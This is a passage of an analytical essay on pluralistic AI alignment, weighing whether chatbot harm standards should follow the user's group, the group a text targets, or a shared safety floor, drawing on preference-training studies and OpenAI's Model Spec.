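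Other safeguards may also stop a text. Developers write principles for their models, train them to refuse some requests and run separate filters, and websites remove posts. If these safeguards work, a group's ratings affect only the cases they leave open. A request for help with stalking would fail under every group's standard, but the joke might pass under some. The worry is therefore mostly about borderline texts, unless fitting a model to a group also weakens its refusals, which the later section on training covers.

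### Men's ratings and women's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Its 1,095 participants, almost all from the United States and Germany, each rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity, which the instructions defined as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups. About three people rated each of the 1,761 pairs of prompts and replies.

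The team used gender-related keywords to select the prompts. Some were questions about why women were so annoying, or why women of a particular nationality were stupid. A model without safety training wrote the replies, sometimes with instructions to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The texts therefore often targeted women, which meant that men were often judging texts about another group.

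Men rated the replies as less toxic. The 18% difference the paper reports is in odds, so if half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. This modest gap may not appear with other texts. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found no significant difference between men and women in how offensive they considered online comments, and Jiang and colleagues found none for sexism after correcting for multiple tests.

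Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from men and women. They used Direct Preference Optimization, a method that works without a separate reward model. It fits the language model itself to pairs of better-rated and worse-rated replies, using the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section with an implicit reward as the score:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

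Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model. A reply has a high reward if training has made it more likely. The group's judgments thus directly shape the model's behavior.

They repeated this with seven small models and had GPT-4o-mini score the new replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). On average across the seven, the models trained on men's ratings scored 0.035 higher than those trained on women's ($p = 0.002$).

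Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with the automated judge about 85% of the time. That sample is too small to confirm a difference of 0.035. But the same judge scored both sets of models, so if it was too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, the error would cancel out.

It is less clear whether the judge was neutral between groups. The researchers also trained models on ratings of emotional awareness, or how well a reply recognizes the user's feelings. Models trained on Black participants' ratings scored 0.046 lower on this quality than models trained on White participants' ratings. Black participants, who had given the original replies higher marks, may have accepted less sensitive replies, or they may have valued something the judge didn't recognize. The toxicity result is ambiguous in the same way, although most people would agree that replies insulting women are toxic.

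Safety training had been removed or reduced in all seven models, so it did little to limit the ratings' effect on the replies. A model with ordinary safety training might show a smaller gap, or none.

The experiment also has no results broken down by target, so the average toxicity score combines insults to women, insults to men and general nastiness. In one published example, a user asks about a man who killed a girl, and the reply calls for torturing him. If the models trained on men's ratings were harsher mainly in cases like that, women lost no protection. The difference of 0.035 fits the third-party argument, but it would also fit raters who were slightly more lenient about everything.

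### Shared standards fail too

The same study supplies a reply to the worry. Ali and colleagues took the toxicity ratings from all participants and combined them in five ways before training. Every version made the models less toxic than they were without training, but by very different amounts:

| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
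| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater per reply | 0.146 |
| Use only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking the majority vote did. That difference, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between men's and women's models. A developer who builds one standard for everyone by majority vote could therefore leave people less protected than one who uses only men's ratings but keeps them all. This is only a possibility, because the study did not run that comparison on equal amounts of data.

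Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The first claim seems right, because averaging and majority voting both leave one label per reply, so having fewer examples can't alone explain majority voting's poor result. The second is less certain. With about three raters and five possible answers, there must have been many ties, which the team broke at random. Majority voting therefore often amounted to picking one person's answer, and it did hardly better than using one rater per reply. The study doesn't show that the lost information came from women or any other targeted group. The very weak result for full agreement has a simpler explanation. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, which left little training data.

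The two best methods both produce a single standard for everyone, so these results are a reason to combine ratings more carefully, but they do not favor separate standards over a well-made shared one.

A shared standard can also match one group's judgments more closely than another's. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial program that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those given by people low in them. This was a pilot study, and the difference was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$).

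*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes errors in the other direction. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Perspective API rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Part of the problem lay in the training labels, since raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

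A shared standard can be too lax about texts that attack a group and too strict about texts the group's members write. Group standards might fix the second problem by letting people who use a dialect judge texts written in it. They wouldn't fix the first, because the people who ask for attacks on a group usually belong to other groups.

### The missing comparison

The worry is about replacing one shared standard with several, so testing it requires comparing a model fitted to one group with a model fitted to everyone. Ali and colleagues instead compared models fitted to men's ratings with models fitted to women's. A model trained on equal numbers of ratings from men and women would probably fall between the two. If it fell exactly halfway, the men's model would be 0.0175 more toxic than the shared model, and the women's model 0.0175 less.

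These differences would cancel out on average, but not necessarily for the people targeted, who are affected by how many demeaning texts the models write. That number depends on who asks. If 90 of 100 requests for the joke about the neighbors come from the man's community and 10 come from the neighbors, a shared standard that allows half of them produces 50 jokes. Separate standards that allow 80% for the man's community and 20% for the neighbors also average 50% across the two groups, but they produce 74 jokes. If each community made half of the requests, the total would be 50 either way. The neighbors' strict standard does little to protect them because it applies only to what they request.

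In a proper test, researchers would take a model with ordinary safety training and fit one copy to a group's ratings and another to an equally large sample of ratings from all groups. They would give both copies real requests from that group's members. Members of each targeted group would then score the replies about them. Reporting these scores separately for each targeted group would show whether any extra toxicity falls on particular groups or is spread evenly. Whether targeted groups' ratings should also set the standard is discussed in the next section.

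No published study appears to have done this. Nor has anyone measured what happens to the targeted people afterward, which would require following what users do with the replies. Cheng and colleagues came closest by asking participants whether they would apologize, but did not check with the people those participants had quarreled with.

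## Should the people a text is about set the standard?

The people a text is about should probably have more say over the standard than they have in most training data, but not the final say. People usually know best whether a text about them is hurtful. But members of a group often disagree about this, and a group that could block every text it found hurtful could also block fair criticism of itself.

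Under this alternative, the standard depends on whom a text is about, regardless of who asks for it. In the invented case of the joke about the stingy neighbors, the chatbot would use the neighbors' ratings whether the man, one of the neighbors or someone outside both communities made the request. The neighbors would have a say even when someone else writes the prompt.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

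Developers rarely have these ratings, because most rater pools include few members of any small group and chatbots constantly write new texts. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system that estimates the ratings. They argue that members of the targeted group are well suited to judge a text because it affects them most and they have experience of such harm.

The system works in three steps:

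1. A language model reads a text and lists the groups it targets. The system converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to a standard name and finds the raters who belong to a listed group.
2. A second model predicts how offensive a given rater would find the text, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Besides the text, it reads a description of the rater's demographics and their answers to a short survey, which asks, for example, whether toxic posts are a problem.
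3. The system combines the two and predicts the ratings of the raters who belong to the targeted group.

Fleisig and colleagues used about 107,000 social media comments, each rated by five people. They compared the system with a baseline that used no information about the raters. The table shows average errors in points on the rating scale (squared points for variance).

| Prediction | Baseline error | System's error | Reduction |
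|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance among a comment's raters | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Each targeted-group member's score | 0.89 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Average score of targeted-group members | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

Some improvement was to be expected, since the baseline had to predict the same score for everybody. The remaining errors are also large for a system that would set a standard. The comments that matter most here are those that members of the targeted group found at least slightly offensive, and for these the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80. Each comment had only five raters, so the targeted group's "average" must often have come from one or two people.

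Identifying the target was harder still. On 100 comments the researchers labeled by hand, the system named exactly the right groups for 58% and got at least part of the list right for 81%. For the remaining 19%, it would have consulted the wrong people or nobody.

Knowing only a rater's race left the error at the baseline of 0.88. Adding the rater's social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem lowered it to 0.79, the same as with full demographic information. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to flag comments for human moderators or to decide where to collect more ratings, but not as a substitute for asking the group.

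### Juries and the worst-served group

A developer can also give the targeted group part of the decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used the same comments to train a model that predicts how each rater would judge a new text. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system draws 100 juries that fit the description. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median average. The jury's makeup can also depend on the text. In one example, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a post mentions #MeToo or to Black raters if it mentions #BLM.

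The average error for individual raters was 0.61, against 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. Sixteen content moderators then designed juries, which reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts on average, and these reversals tended to be on the more divisive comments. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they want developers to publish the composition of their juries so that people can object.

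Max-min training instead looks after whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, borrowed the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. In simplified form, their goal is:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

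Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of groups and $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The last term penalizes moving too far from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The method sorts raters into clusters with similar preferences and fits a reward model to each cluster. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

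The experiments tested preferences such as brevity rather than harm, and GPT-4 simulated the raters in the larger ones. In one of these, one group had ten raters for every rater in the other. An ordinary reward model trained on their choices predicted the smaller group's choices 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the smaller group's preferences, a language model trained on that reward beat the original model 45% of the time, while one trained with the max-min method beat it 60% of the time. Ordinary training with equal numbers of raters from both groups reached 52%, so recruiting more minority raters might produce some of the improvement. Each test used only 50 prompts.

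### One joke, four verdicts

Suppose the chatbot can tell the joke as asked, tell a milder version, tell it about a stingy man without giving his nationality, or refuse. The neighbors dislike even the version without a nationality, because everyone knows who it is about. The table gives invented satisfaction scores from 0 to 10, which are the same for all members of a community.

| Reply | Man's community (30% of raters) | Third community (60%) | Neighbors (10%) | Lowest score |
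|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke as asked | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milder joke | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Joke without a nationality | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

Each rule picks a different reply:

- **The user's group** picks the joke as asked, which the man's community scores at 9.
- **Majority vote** picks the milder joke, the favorite of 60% of raters.
- **The targeted group** picks the refusal, which the neighbors score at 7.
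- **Max-min** picks the joke without a nationality, because no group scores it below 5.

A jury's verdict depends on how many seats each group gets. With two jurors from the man's community, four from the third community and six neighbors, the joke without a nationality wins with an average score of 5.3, against 5.0 for refusing. If two seats move from the third community to the neighbors, refusing wins by 5.5 to 5.2.

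Ordinary reward training would favor the majority's preference here. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, such training ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is an old voting rule called the Borda count. The milder joke wins 83% of these comparisons. It would win just as often if the neighbors hated it, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers, not how much they mind the other. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should fix this while training the reward model, since later corrections don't remove the cause.

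### Max-min leaves out people who aren't asked

Even max-min, the rule that looks most likely to protect the neighbors, can do so only if some of them give feedback, because Chakraborty and colleagues define their groups among the people who give it. Without the neighbors' ratings, the lowest scores for the four replies become 5, 7, 5 and 1, so max-min picks the milder joke, which the neighbors would have scored at 2. Neighbors who use the chatbot still get no protection unless they rate replies to other people's requests, not just their own.

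Including the neighbors isn't enough either if each group's scores still have their own arbitrary zero, the problem described in the first section. If all the neighbors' scores were 5 points higher, the lowest scores would again be 5, 7, 5 and 1, and max-min would pick the milder joke, as it does when the neighbors are left out.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers a partial solution. It measures each person's welfare as their gain or loss relative to a random choice between two replies, which gives everyone the same zero point. Developers would still have to decide how to compare one person's unit of gain with another's. The paper also derives rules that maximize total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, with max-min as a special case. A developer could apply such a limit to people who never use the chatbot, but would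 first have to find out what those people prefer.

### What researchers have tried with language models

Some of these rules are now used in language-model training. *MPO* (2025), a method for combining models aligned with different preferences, describes max-min as one of two common approaches, both with practical limitations. *Algorithmic Impact* tested its rules on real preferences, including preferences between language models' replies. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says some links between social choice and alignment are not yet settled practice.

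Researchers have applied the targeted-group standard mainly to classifiers. For *ModelCitizens*, three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts. The researchers trained copies of a language model to label posts as toxic or not, then graded them against the targeted group's ratings of 669 other posts.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
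| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Targeted group's | 75.2% |

The last two rows differ by only about two posts, even though the grading favored the model trained on the targeted group's labels. Recruiting half the raters from the targeted group may therefore bring most of the benefit without giving that group sole control.

No published study appears to have trained a chatbot's reward model on each targeted group's ratings of replies about that group. The models that Ali and colleagues trained on women's ratings come close, since many of the prompts were about women.

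### Who speaks for the group?

Members of a group can disagree even about slurs that target them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women to judge 100 posts each that contained a slur for their own group. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21. The study recruited just 21 raters through networks of AI researchers, and a more varied sample might well have disagreed even more. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group doesn't by itself make someone's labels a reliable standard.

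Outsiders disagree too, so disagreement within the targeted group isn't a reason to ask them instead. Fleisig and colleagues suggest taking particular care with texts that divide the group, for example by sending them to a human moderator. But a chatbot usually has to answer at once, so its developer has to choose a cutoff on the group's behalf. If 30% of the neighbors find a joke demeaning, a majority rule would allow it, but a rule that lets one-quarter of them block a text would not.

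Raters who know that their answers set the standard may also exaggerate. A neighbor who finds a joke slightly offensive can shift the group's average more by calling it very offensive. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that raters lose this incentive when each question is handled separately and only their preference between two options is counted. But strong objections then count no more than mild ones.

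### Slurs and dialect

Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, as signs of pride or friendship. Chance and colleagues asked their raters to judge each post twice, once as if its author belonged to the group and once as if the author did not. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQIA+ people, the raters tended to flag fewer posts as hate speech when they imagined that a group member had written them.

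The toxicity program Perspective API can't tell whether a slur's author belongs to the group it targets. For posts with the slur against Black people, its scores differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of raters who flagged a post when they imagined an outsider wrote it, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

The targeted-group standard is hard to apply because the group's own judgment depends on who is speaking. To follow it, a chatbot would need to know whether the user belongs to the group, which makes the user's group relevant again. It is also unclear who counts as the speaker when a chatbot drafts a message for a Black user to send. A developer might avoid some of these problems by treating derogatory uses separately. When raters considered a slur derogatory, the author's identity seemed to make little difference to whether they would report it, though the sample was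 too small for statistically significant results.

Dialect raises a different problem for the targeted-group standard. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models are biased against African American Language, but a text in that dialect may not be about any group, in which case there is no targeted group to consult. The obvious remedy is to consult people who write in the dialect. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) did something similar when it studied whether African American and LGBTQ raters judge comments written by or about their own groups differently from other people.

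### Rival groups and fair criticism

A text can also target several groups or set one against another. Suppose a user wants help with an article that says the neighbors drove a fourth people off its land. The neighbors may find the article defamatory, while the fourth people may find the chatbot's refusal to help demeaning. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that such texts are harder for their approach. Their system combines the members of all targeted groups, so the result could depend on which group has more raters. Requiring every targeted group's approval would avoid this but give each group a veto.

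Giving a text's targets a veto can protect people who deserve criticism. The targets in Fleisig and colleagues' results include racists, so under a strict version of the standard, racists would decide whether a condemnation of racism is acceptable. *ModelCitizens* lists Muslims as the target of a post that tells women not to wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. Many Muslims might find the post demeaning, but a woman whose family forced her to wear a hijab might want help writing something similar.

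Targeted groups may use a veto less than critics expect. In *ModelCitizens*, which used human raters, members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, more often because outsiders flagged something that members considered harmless. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), which used language models as raters, started from the opposite hypothesis, that members flag too much in order to protect their group. However, the posts in *ModelCitizens* began as short machine-written statements, so the results are weak evidence of how believers would rate a serious critique of their religion.

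Developers can also reduce the danger by asking raters whether a text demeans people, rather than whether they dislike it, or by giving the group's ratings a large share of the decision, as in a jury. Another option is to restrict the standard to certain groups. *ModelCitizens*, for example, covers only eight groups that have historically faced hate speech. This restriction would exclude racists, but somebody would have to decide which groups qualify, and a small group that nobody thought of would get no protection.

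### The burden on raters

The standard requires people to read abuse of their own group, and the smaller the group, the more each member has to read. The *ModelCitizens* researchers gave raters warnings and a guide to mental health resources, and paid at least $16 an hour. Chance and colleagues allowed about two weeks for the task and encouraged breaks. Of the 54 people who signed up, 21 finished. This suggests that such ratings are hard to collect, but it isn't clear evidence of distress, because the study doesn't establish why the others dropped out. Fleisig and colleagues point out that in countries that persecute a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves.

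Predicting raters' judgments would spare them some of this reading, but language models have so far predicted those judgments poorly. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tested how well four models could predict which texts different cultural groups would consider unsafe. They did badly enough that the paper cautions against replacing human judgments with either prompted or specially trained models.

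Newer models can look better than this if researchers compare them only with the pooled ratings of all groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested whether language models could replace the human raters of the DICES chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test used the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx raters, so a developer who relied on the overall result could have used them in place of Latinx raters, whose judgments they didn't match.

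## Which protections would stay fixed, and which could vary?

Most proposals would let people choose how much swearing they get but would forbid helping anyone with violence. The proposals differ on texts that demean a group without calling for violence. Critics of group standards worry most about such texts.

The rules in the previous section determine how much each group's ratings count. Another approach is to settle some questions in a way that no group's ratings can change. Its supporters sort protections into layers, each controlled by a different party. Three requests help compare their schemes: a short story full of swearing, the joke about the stingy neighbors, and a post urging people to attack the neighbors.

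### Settings for what people see

Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed an early scheme for social media posts in a February 2017 letter (Fortune, 2017). Facebook had almost two billion users, and Zuckerberg thought a single set of standards for all of them was becoming less feasible. Europeans, for example, complained more than others when Facebook took down nudity. The company had also removed newsworthy videos of police violence, and it had misjudged hate speech both by removing acceptable posts and by leaving hateful ones up. Its reviewers checked more than 100 million items a month, so even with 99% accuracy they would make about a million mistakes a month.

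He suggested a system that would work like this:

- Facebook asks each person where they draw the line on nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity, and the answers become that person's settings.
- Anyone who doesn't answer gets whatever the majority in their region chose.
- Facebook removes a post only if it goes beyond the most permissive setting on offer. It hides milder posts from people whose settings exclude them, or shows a warning first.

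Facebook would also keep blocking some content under its own standards and local laws. Users would control what they see, regional majorities would control the defaults, and the company and lawmakers would control the outer limit. A very tolerant newcomer could lower that limit under the first section's formula, but not here, because the company decides which settings to offer.

The plan suits swearing well, because a person who dislikes it doesn't see it and loses little if other people do. It is less suited to the joke. A neighbor with strict settings would not see the joke, but her landlord might, because his own settings determine what he sees. The settings protect people as readers but do little for the people a post is about. And neighbors who are a minority in the man's region and never answer the questions would get his community's default settings.

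It isn't clear that Zuckerberg wanted settings for such jokes. His four examples don't include demeaning speech, although elsewhere in the letter he mentions that some people don't want to see offensive speech. If Facebook offered no setting for demeaning speech, such jokes would fall under the company's own standards.

Settings protect even fewer people with a chatbot than on Facebook. On Facebook, a reader's settings can keep out what other people write. A chatbot follows the settings of the person it writes for, so if that person reads one of its jokes aloud at work, his colleagues' settings don't protect them.

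### Limits that users can't override

Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier scheme for language models, and for text that can affect people other than the user. Nothing in a lower tier may violate a higher one.

The law forbids severely harmful content, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user or the company wants. Each company or developer community then sets its own limits on legal behavior that poses risks to society or divides opinion. One developer might let users adapt a model to tell "anti-woke" jokes or adopt far-right or far-left values, while another allows only centrist positions. Users control the rest, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers about them.

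The replies open to personalization are therefore those that pass three tests at once:

$$Z = C \cap L \cap O$$

Here $C$ is the set of replies the model can write, $L$ the set that the law allows and $O$ the set that the organization allows. A group's preferences can pick replies from $Z$ but can't add any to it. If the organization excludes the joke, it stays excluded even though 70% of the man's community prefers it to a refusal.

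But $L$ differs between countries and $O$ between companies. If the law allows the joke, a company's ban protects the neighbors only from that company's customers, and the man could switch to a competitor or adapt a model himself. Kirk and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, a model whose training let it produce extremely toxic language at scale. People who train their own models set their own $O$, so only the law limits them.

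OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), for example, gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who may override it. The table shows four of the five levels. An app maker here is a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models.

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example of what it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation, including OpenAI | Hateful content about protected groups |
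| System | OpenAI | Erotica and extreme gore |
| User | An app maker or user, by explicit instruction | Gratuitous abuse of a person |
| Guideline | An app maker or user, explicitly or through context | Swearing |

These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither description mentions a change to the rule on hateful content, though both updates included unspecified small edits.

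OpenAI's published examples show what its model may and may not write. The model will roast a short, balding professor who asks for it, but it refuses to give a user new ways to taunt a gay schoolmate and offers jokes that put nobody down instead. It may write a roommate advertisement that excludes parents, but must leave out a line that excludes white people. It may also argue that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, because that criticizes a practice. Because OpenAI's rule depends on what a text does to people, not on whether the targeted group approves of it, the group is less able to block fair criticism.

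OpenAI also bars personalization in consumer products such as ChatGPT from ever overriding a rule above the guideline level. The model may swear with a user whose history suggests they like it. It may be abusive only if the user explicitly asks, and it may not write hateful content for anyone. These rules are close to a shared safety floor with adjustable thresholds above it.

However, only the root rules stay fixed for every group. OpenAI encourages app makers to follow the limit on personalization but doesn't require it, so an app for one community could permit more abuse of individuals. Users can't change system rules, but OpenAI can loosen them for some people, and it has said that it is exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts.

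### What counts as demeaning?

The root rule on hateful content covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanizes a protected group. If the joke about the neighbors demeans them, the chatbot should refuse to tell it to anyone. Judging by the other examples, it might instead offer a joke about a stingy man without giving his nationality. That was the option no group rated below 5 in the previous section's invented scores.

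A neighbor who wants a joke about her own group would get the same answer. OpenAI makes exceptions for critical, analytical and educational uses, but lists none for members of the group. Chance and colleagues' findings on reclaimed slurs suggest that many people would find that too strict. But an exception for members would be hard to apply, because anyone can claim to belong.

The model may also transform text that a user supplies, such as by translating it or correcting its grammar, even if it wouldn't be allowed to write that text itself. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the content and other tools can do the same job. That holds for the user but less clearly for the neighbors, since a translated joke can reach people who couldn't have read the original.

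The larger difficulty is that people can interpret "demeans" differently, so a root rule needs a shared interpretation as well as shared wording. The man's community and the neighbors could both accept a ban on demeaning language and still disagree about whether it covers this joke. If a company used only the ratings of the man's community to teach a model what the word means, the rule's wording would be the same for everybody, but the model would apply it leniently to jokes about the neighbors.

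Worked examples can supply some of that interpretation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company pairs acceptable and unacceptable replies to hard prompts near important boundaries, but keeps the number of examples fairly small. It also acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the rules. No published example shows how to handle a mild ethnic joke like those people tell at dinner, so the model has to infer the answer from cruder cases.

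### A floor without a rule on hate

Kirk and colleagues rely on lawmakers and companies to choose the limits. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want the limits to follow from general aims instead. They argue that many majority views are a bad target for AI. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. A chatbot that matched local opinion would have to reflect such views.

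They distinguish three kinds of adaptation:

- **Surface conventions** can vary freely. They include language, formality, dietary assumptions and guesses about missing context, such as which country's law applies to a contract.
- **Legitimate value tradeoffs** can also vary. Advice about a career or an aging parent may give more weight to the family in one culture and to the individual in another.
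- **Adaptations that break the floor** are off limits. The floor consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

Kazeev and Phan treat competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how the model may pursue it. The model looks for the reply that best solves the user's problem within those limits. It can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a customer's testimonial, even if doing so would increase sales. If every useful reply would break a limit, the model declines.

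The floor rules out helping with a bribe, even where most people regard bribery as normal, because the model may not help anyone break the law in that way. But the joke doesn't clearly violate any of the four requirements. A joke isn't normally a factual claim, so telling it is neither inaccurate nor dishonest, and it is legal in many places. If the user wants to make his dinner guests laugh, a joke that does so is a competent reply.

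Even so, Kazeev and Phan would probably reject the joke. They say a model breaks the floor if it reproduces the exact frequency of misogyny in a population. They also want AI developers to defend the commitments that keep models from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. These positions are hard to derive entirely from competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan could appeal to accuracy, because the joke relies on an unsupported generalization about the neighbors. But that argument works better against an article that presents the stereotype as fact, and it would not exclude a cruel joke based on a true statistic. To exclude such jokes reliably, they would need another requirement, such as equal respect for people.

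Their floor is also somewhat flexible. They accept a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. They hope to raise the standard as institutions allow. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They argue that each item in the floor is justified by something other than popular opinion, a claim that a later section examines.

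### Three requests, four schemes

The table applies each scheme to the three requests.

| Scheme | Story full of swearing | Joke demeaning the neighbors | Post urging attacks on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2017 plan | Each reader's settings decide | Unclear: either settings or company standards | Presumably blocked under standards or law |
| Kirk and colleagues | User decides, within company limits | Company decides, if the joke is legal | Law forbids it where it counts as incitement |
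| Kazeev and Phan | Can vary, as a matter of style | Unclear: no listed requirement forbids it, but they reject similar content | Lawfulness forbids it |
| OpenAI | Allowed if the user asks for it | Refused for everyone, if it counts as demeaning | Refused for everyone |

All four allow the swearing to vary, though a company under Kirk and colleagues' scheme could still choose to ban it. The story mainly affects people who choose to read it, and they can easily ask for a cleaner version.

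The schemes also agree on a plain call for violence, but for different reasons, and they agree less as the wording gets vaguer. Kirk and colleagues give incitement to genocide as their example for the legal tier. A post saying that somebody should teach the neighbors a lesson might be criminal in one country and legal in another. Where it is legal, Kirk and colleagues' scheme leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI forbids any use of its models to facilitate acts of violence, so its answer depends less on where the user lives.

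Almost every scheme gives a different answer about the joke. Because the joke, unlike the story, can affect people who didn't ask for it, the user's taste isn't a sufficient reason to allow it. It is also legal in many countries, unlike the call for violence, so the law often doesn't settle the question. Someone else has to decide, and the schemes differ on who that should be. OpenAI's rule is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' scheme, which lets a company adopt that rule and lets its competitors adopt the opposite one.

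Group standards matter most for borderline texts, so the agreement about violence helps the neighbors only a little. If the floor forbade only incitement, the man's community could set its own standard for the joke.

### Letting groups only tighten the standard

A one-way rule would avoid much of this argument. Any group could make its standard stricter than the shared one, but none could make it looser. If $A(x)$ is the set of replies that the shared standard allows for a prompt $x$, and $A_g(x)$ is the set that group $g$ allows, the rule is:

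$$A_g(x) \subseteq A(x)$$

The rule compares sets of replies, so it doesn't need a common scale for the groups' scores. It also works for groups that are strict about some things and lenient about others, like the US conservatives in Sap and colleagues' study. A standard fitted to them could limit swearing further but could not allow any anti-Black text that the shared standard forbids.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced stricter standards for users aged 13 to 17. The ordinary safety rules still apply to them, but the model should also refuse some requests because of their age, including sexualized or violent immersive roleplay. Recommendation systems like those in *SafeCRS* could also add restrictions for some users on top of the ordinary rules. If a system hides a horror film from someone who would have enjoyed it, that person can watch something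 else.

The rule benefits third parties because no group's model may write a demeaning text that the shared standard forbids. As long as that standard doesn't change, the neighbors keep at least as much protection from such texts as they had before.

The shared standard may not stay there. Under a strict one-way rule, a group that wants more swearing can get it only if the company allows it for everyone. The company could choose a permissive shared standard and give most people stricter defaults, much as Facebook planned to do. That is harmless for swearing, but doing the same with the joke would produce the outcome the rule was supposed to prevent.

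In the third section's example, the man's community makes 90 of 100 requests for the joke and the neighbors make 10. If the company loosens the shared standard from allowing half of the requests to allowing 80%, and the neighbors tighten theirs to 20%, every group has obeyed the one-way rule. But the chatbot now tells the joke 74 times instead of 50, 72 times for the man's community and twice for the neighbors. The neighbors therefore need a shared standard that is already strict about demeaning texts, and setting one would bring back the disagreement about the joke.

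OpenAI combines the two approaches. A user can loosen the default on swearing, but nobody can loosen the rule on hateful content. This seems better than a one-way rule for everything, because people can allow swearing in a story without also being able to allow a hateful joke.

### When stricter rules withhold information

A stricter standard can also hurt the people it is applied to, some of whom may not belong to the group it is meant to protect. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to a version with stronger protections if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. When the protected group is small, even a fairly accurate system can restrict many people by mistake. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and that such a system recognizes 90 of them but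 mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. It would place 45 adults in the teenage version, where they would make up a third of the users.

Some members of a group may need the content that the group wants to exclude. Kazeev and Phan describe a chatbot that follows local opinion by leaving same-sex couples out of its replies. The one-way rule would permit this, since the community has only removed replies that the shared standard allowed. A gay teenager in that community would lose information that teenagers elsewhere can get. As the second section showed, a group standard can be wrong for about four in ten people on divisive items. If the standard is wrong about swearing, these people see words they dislike or miss a joke, but if it is wrong about health, sexuality or how to leave a violent home, they may not find help.

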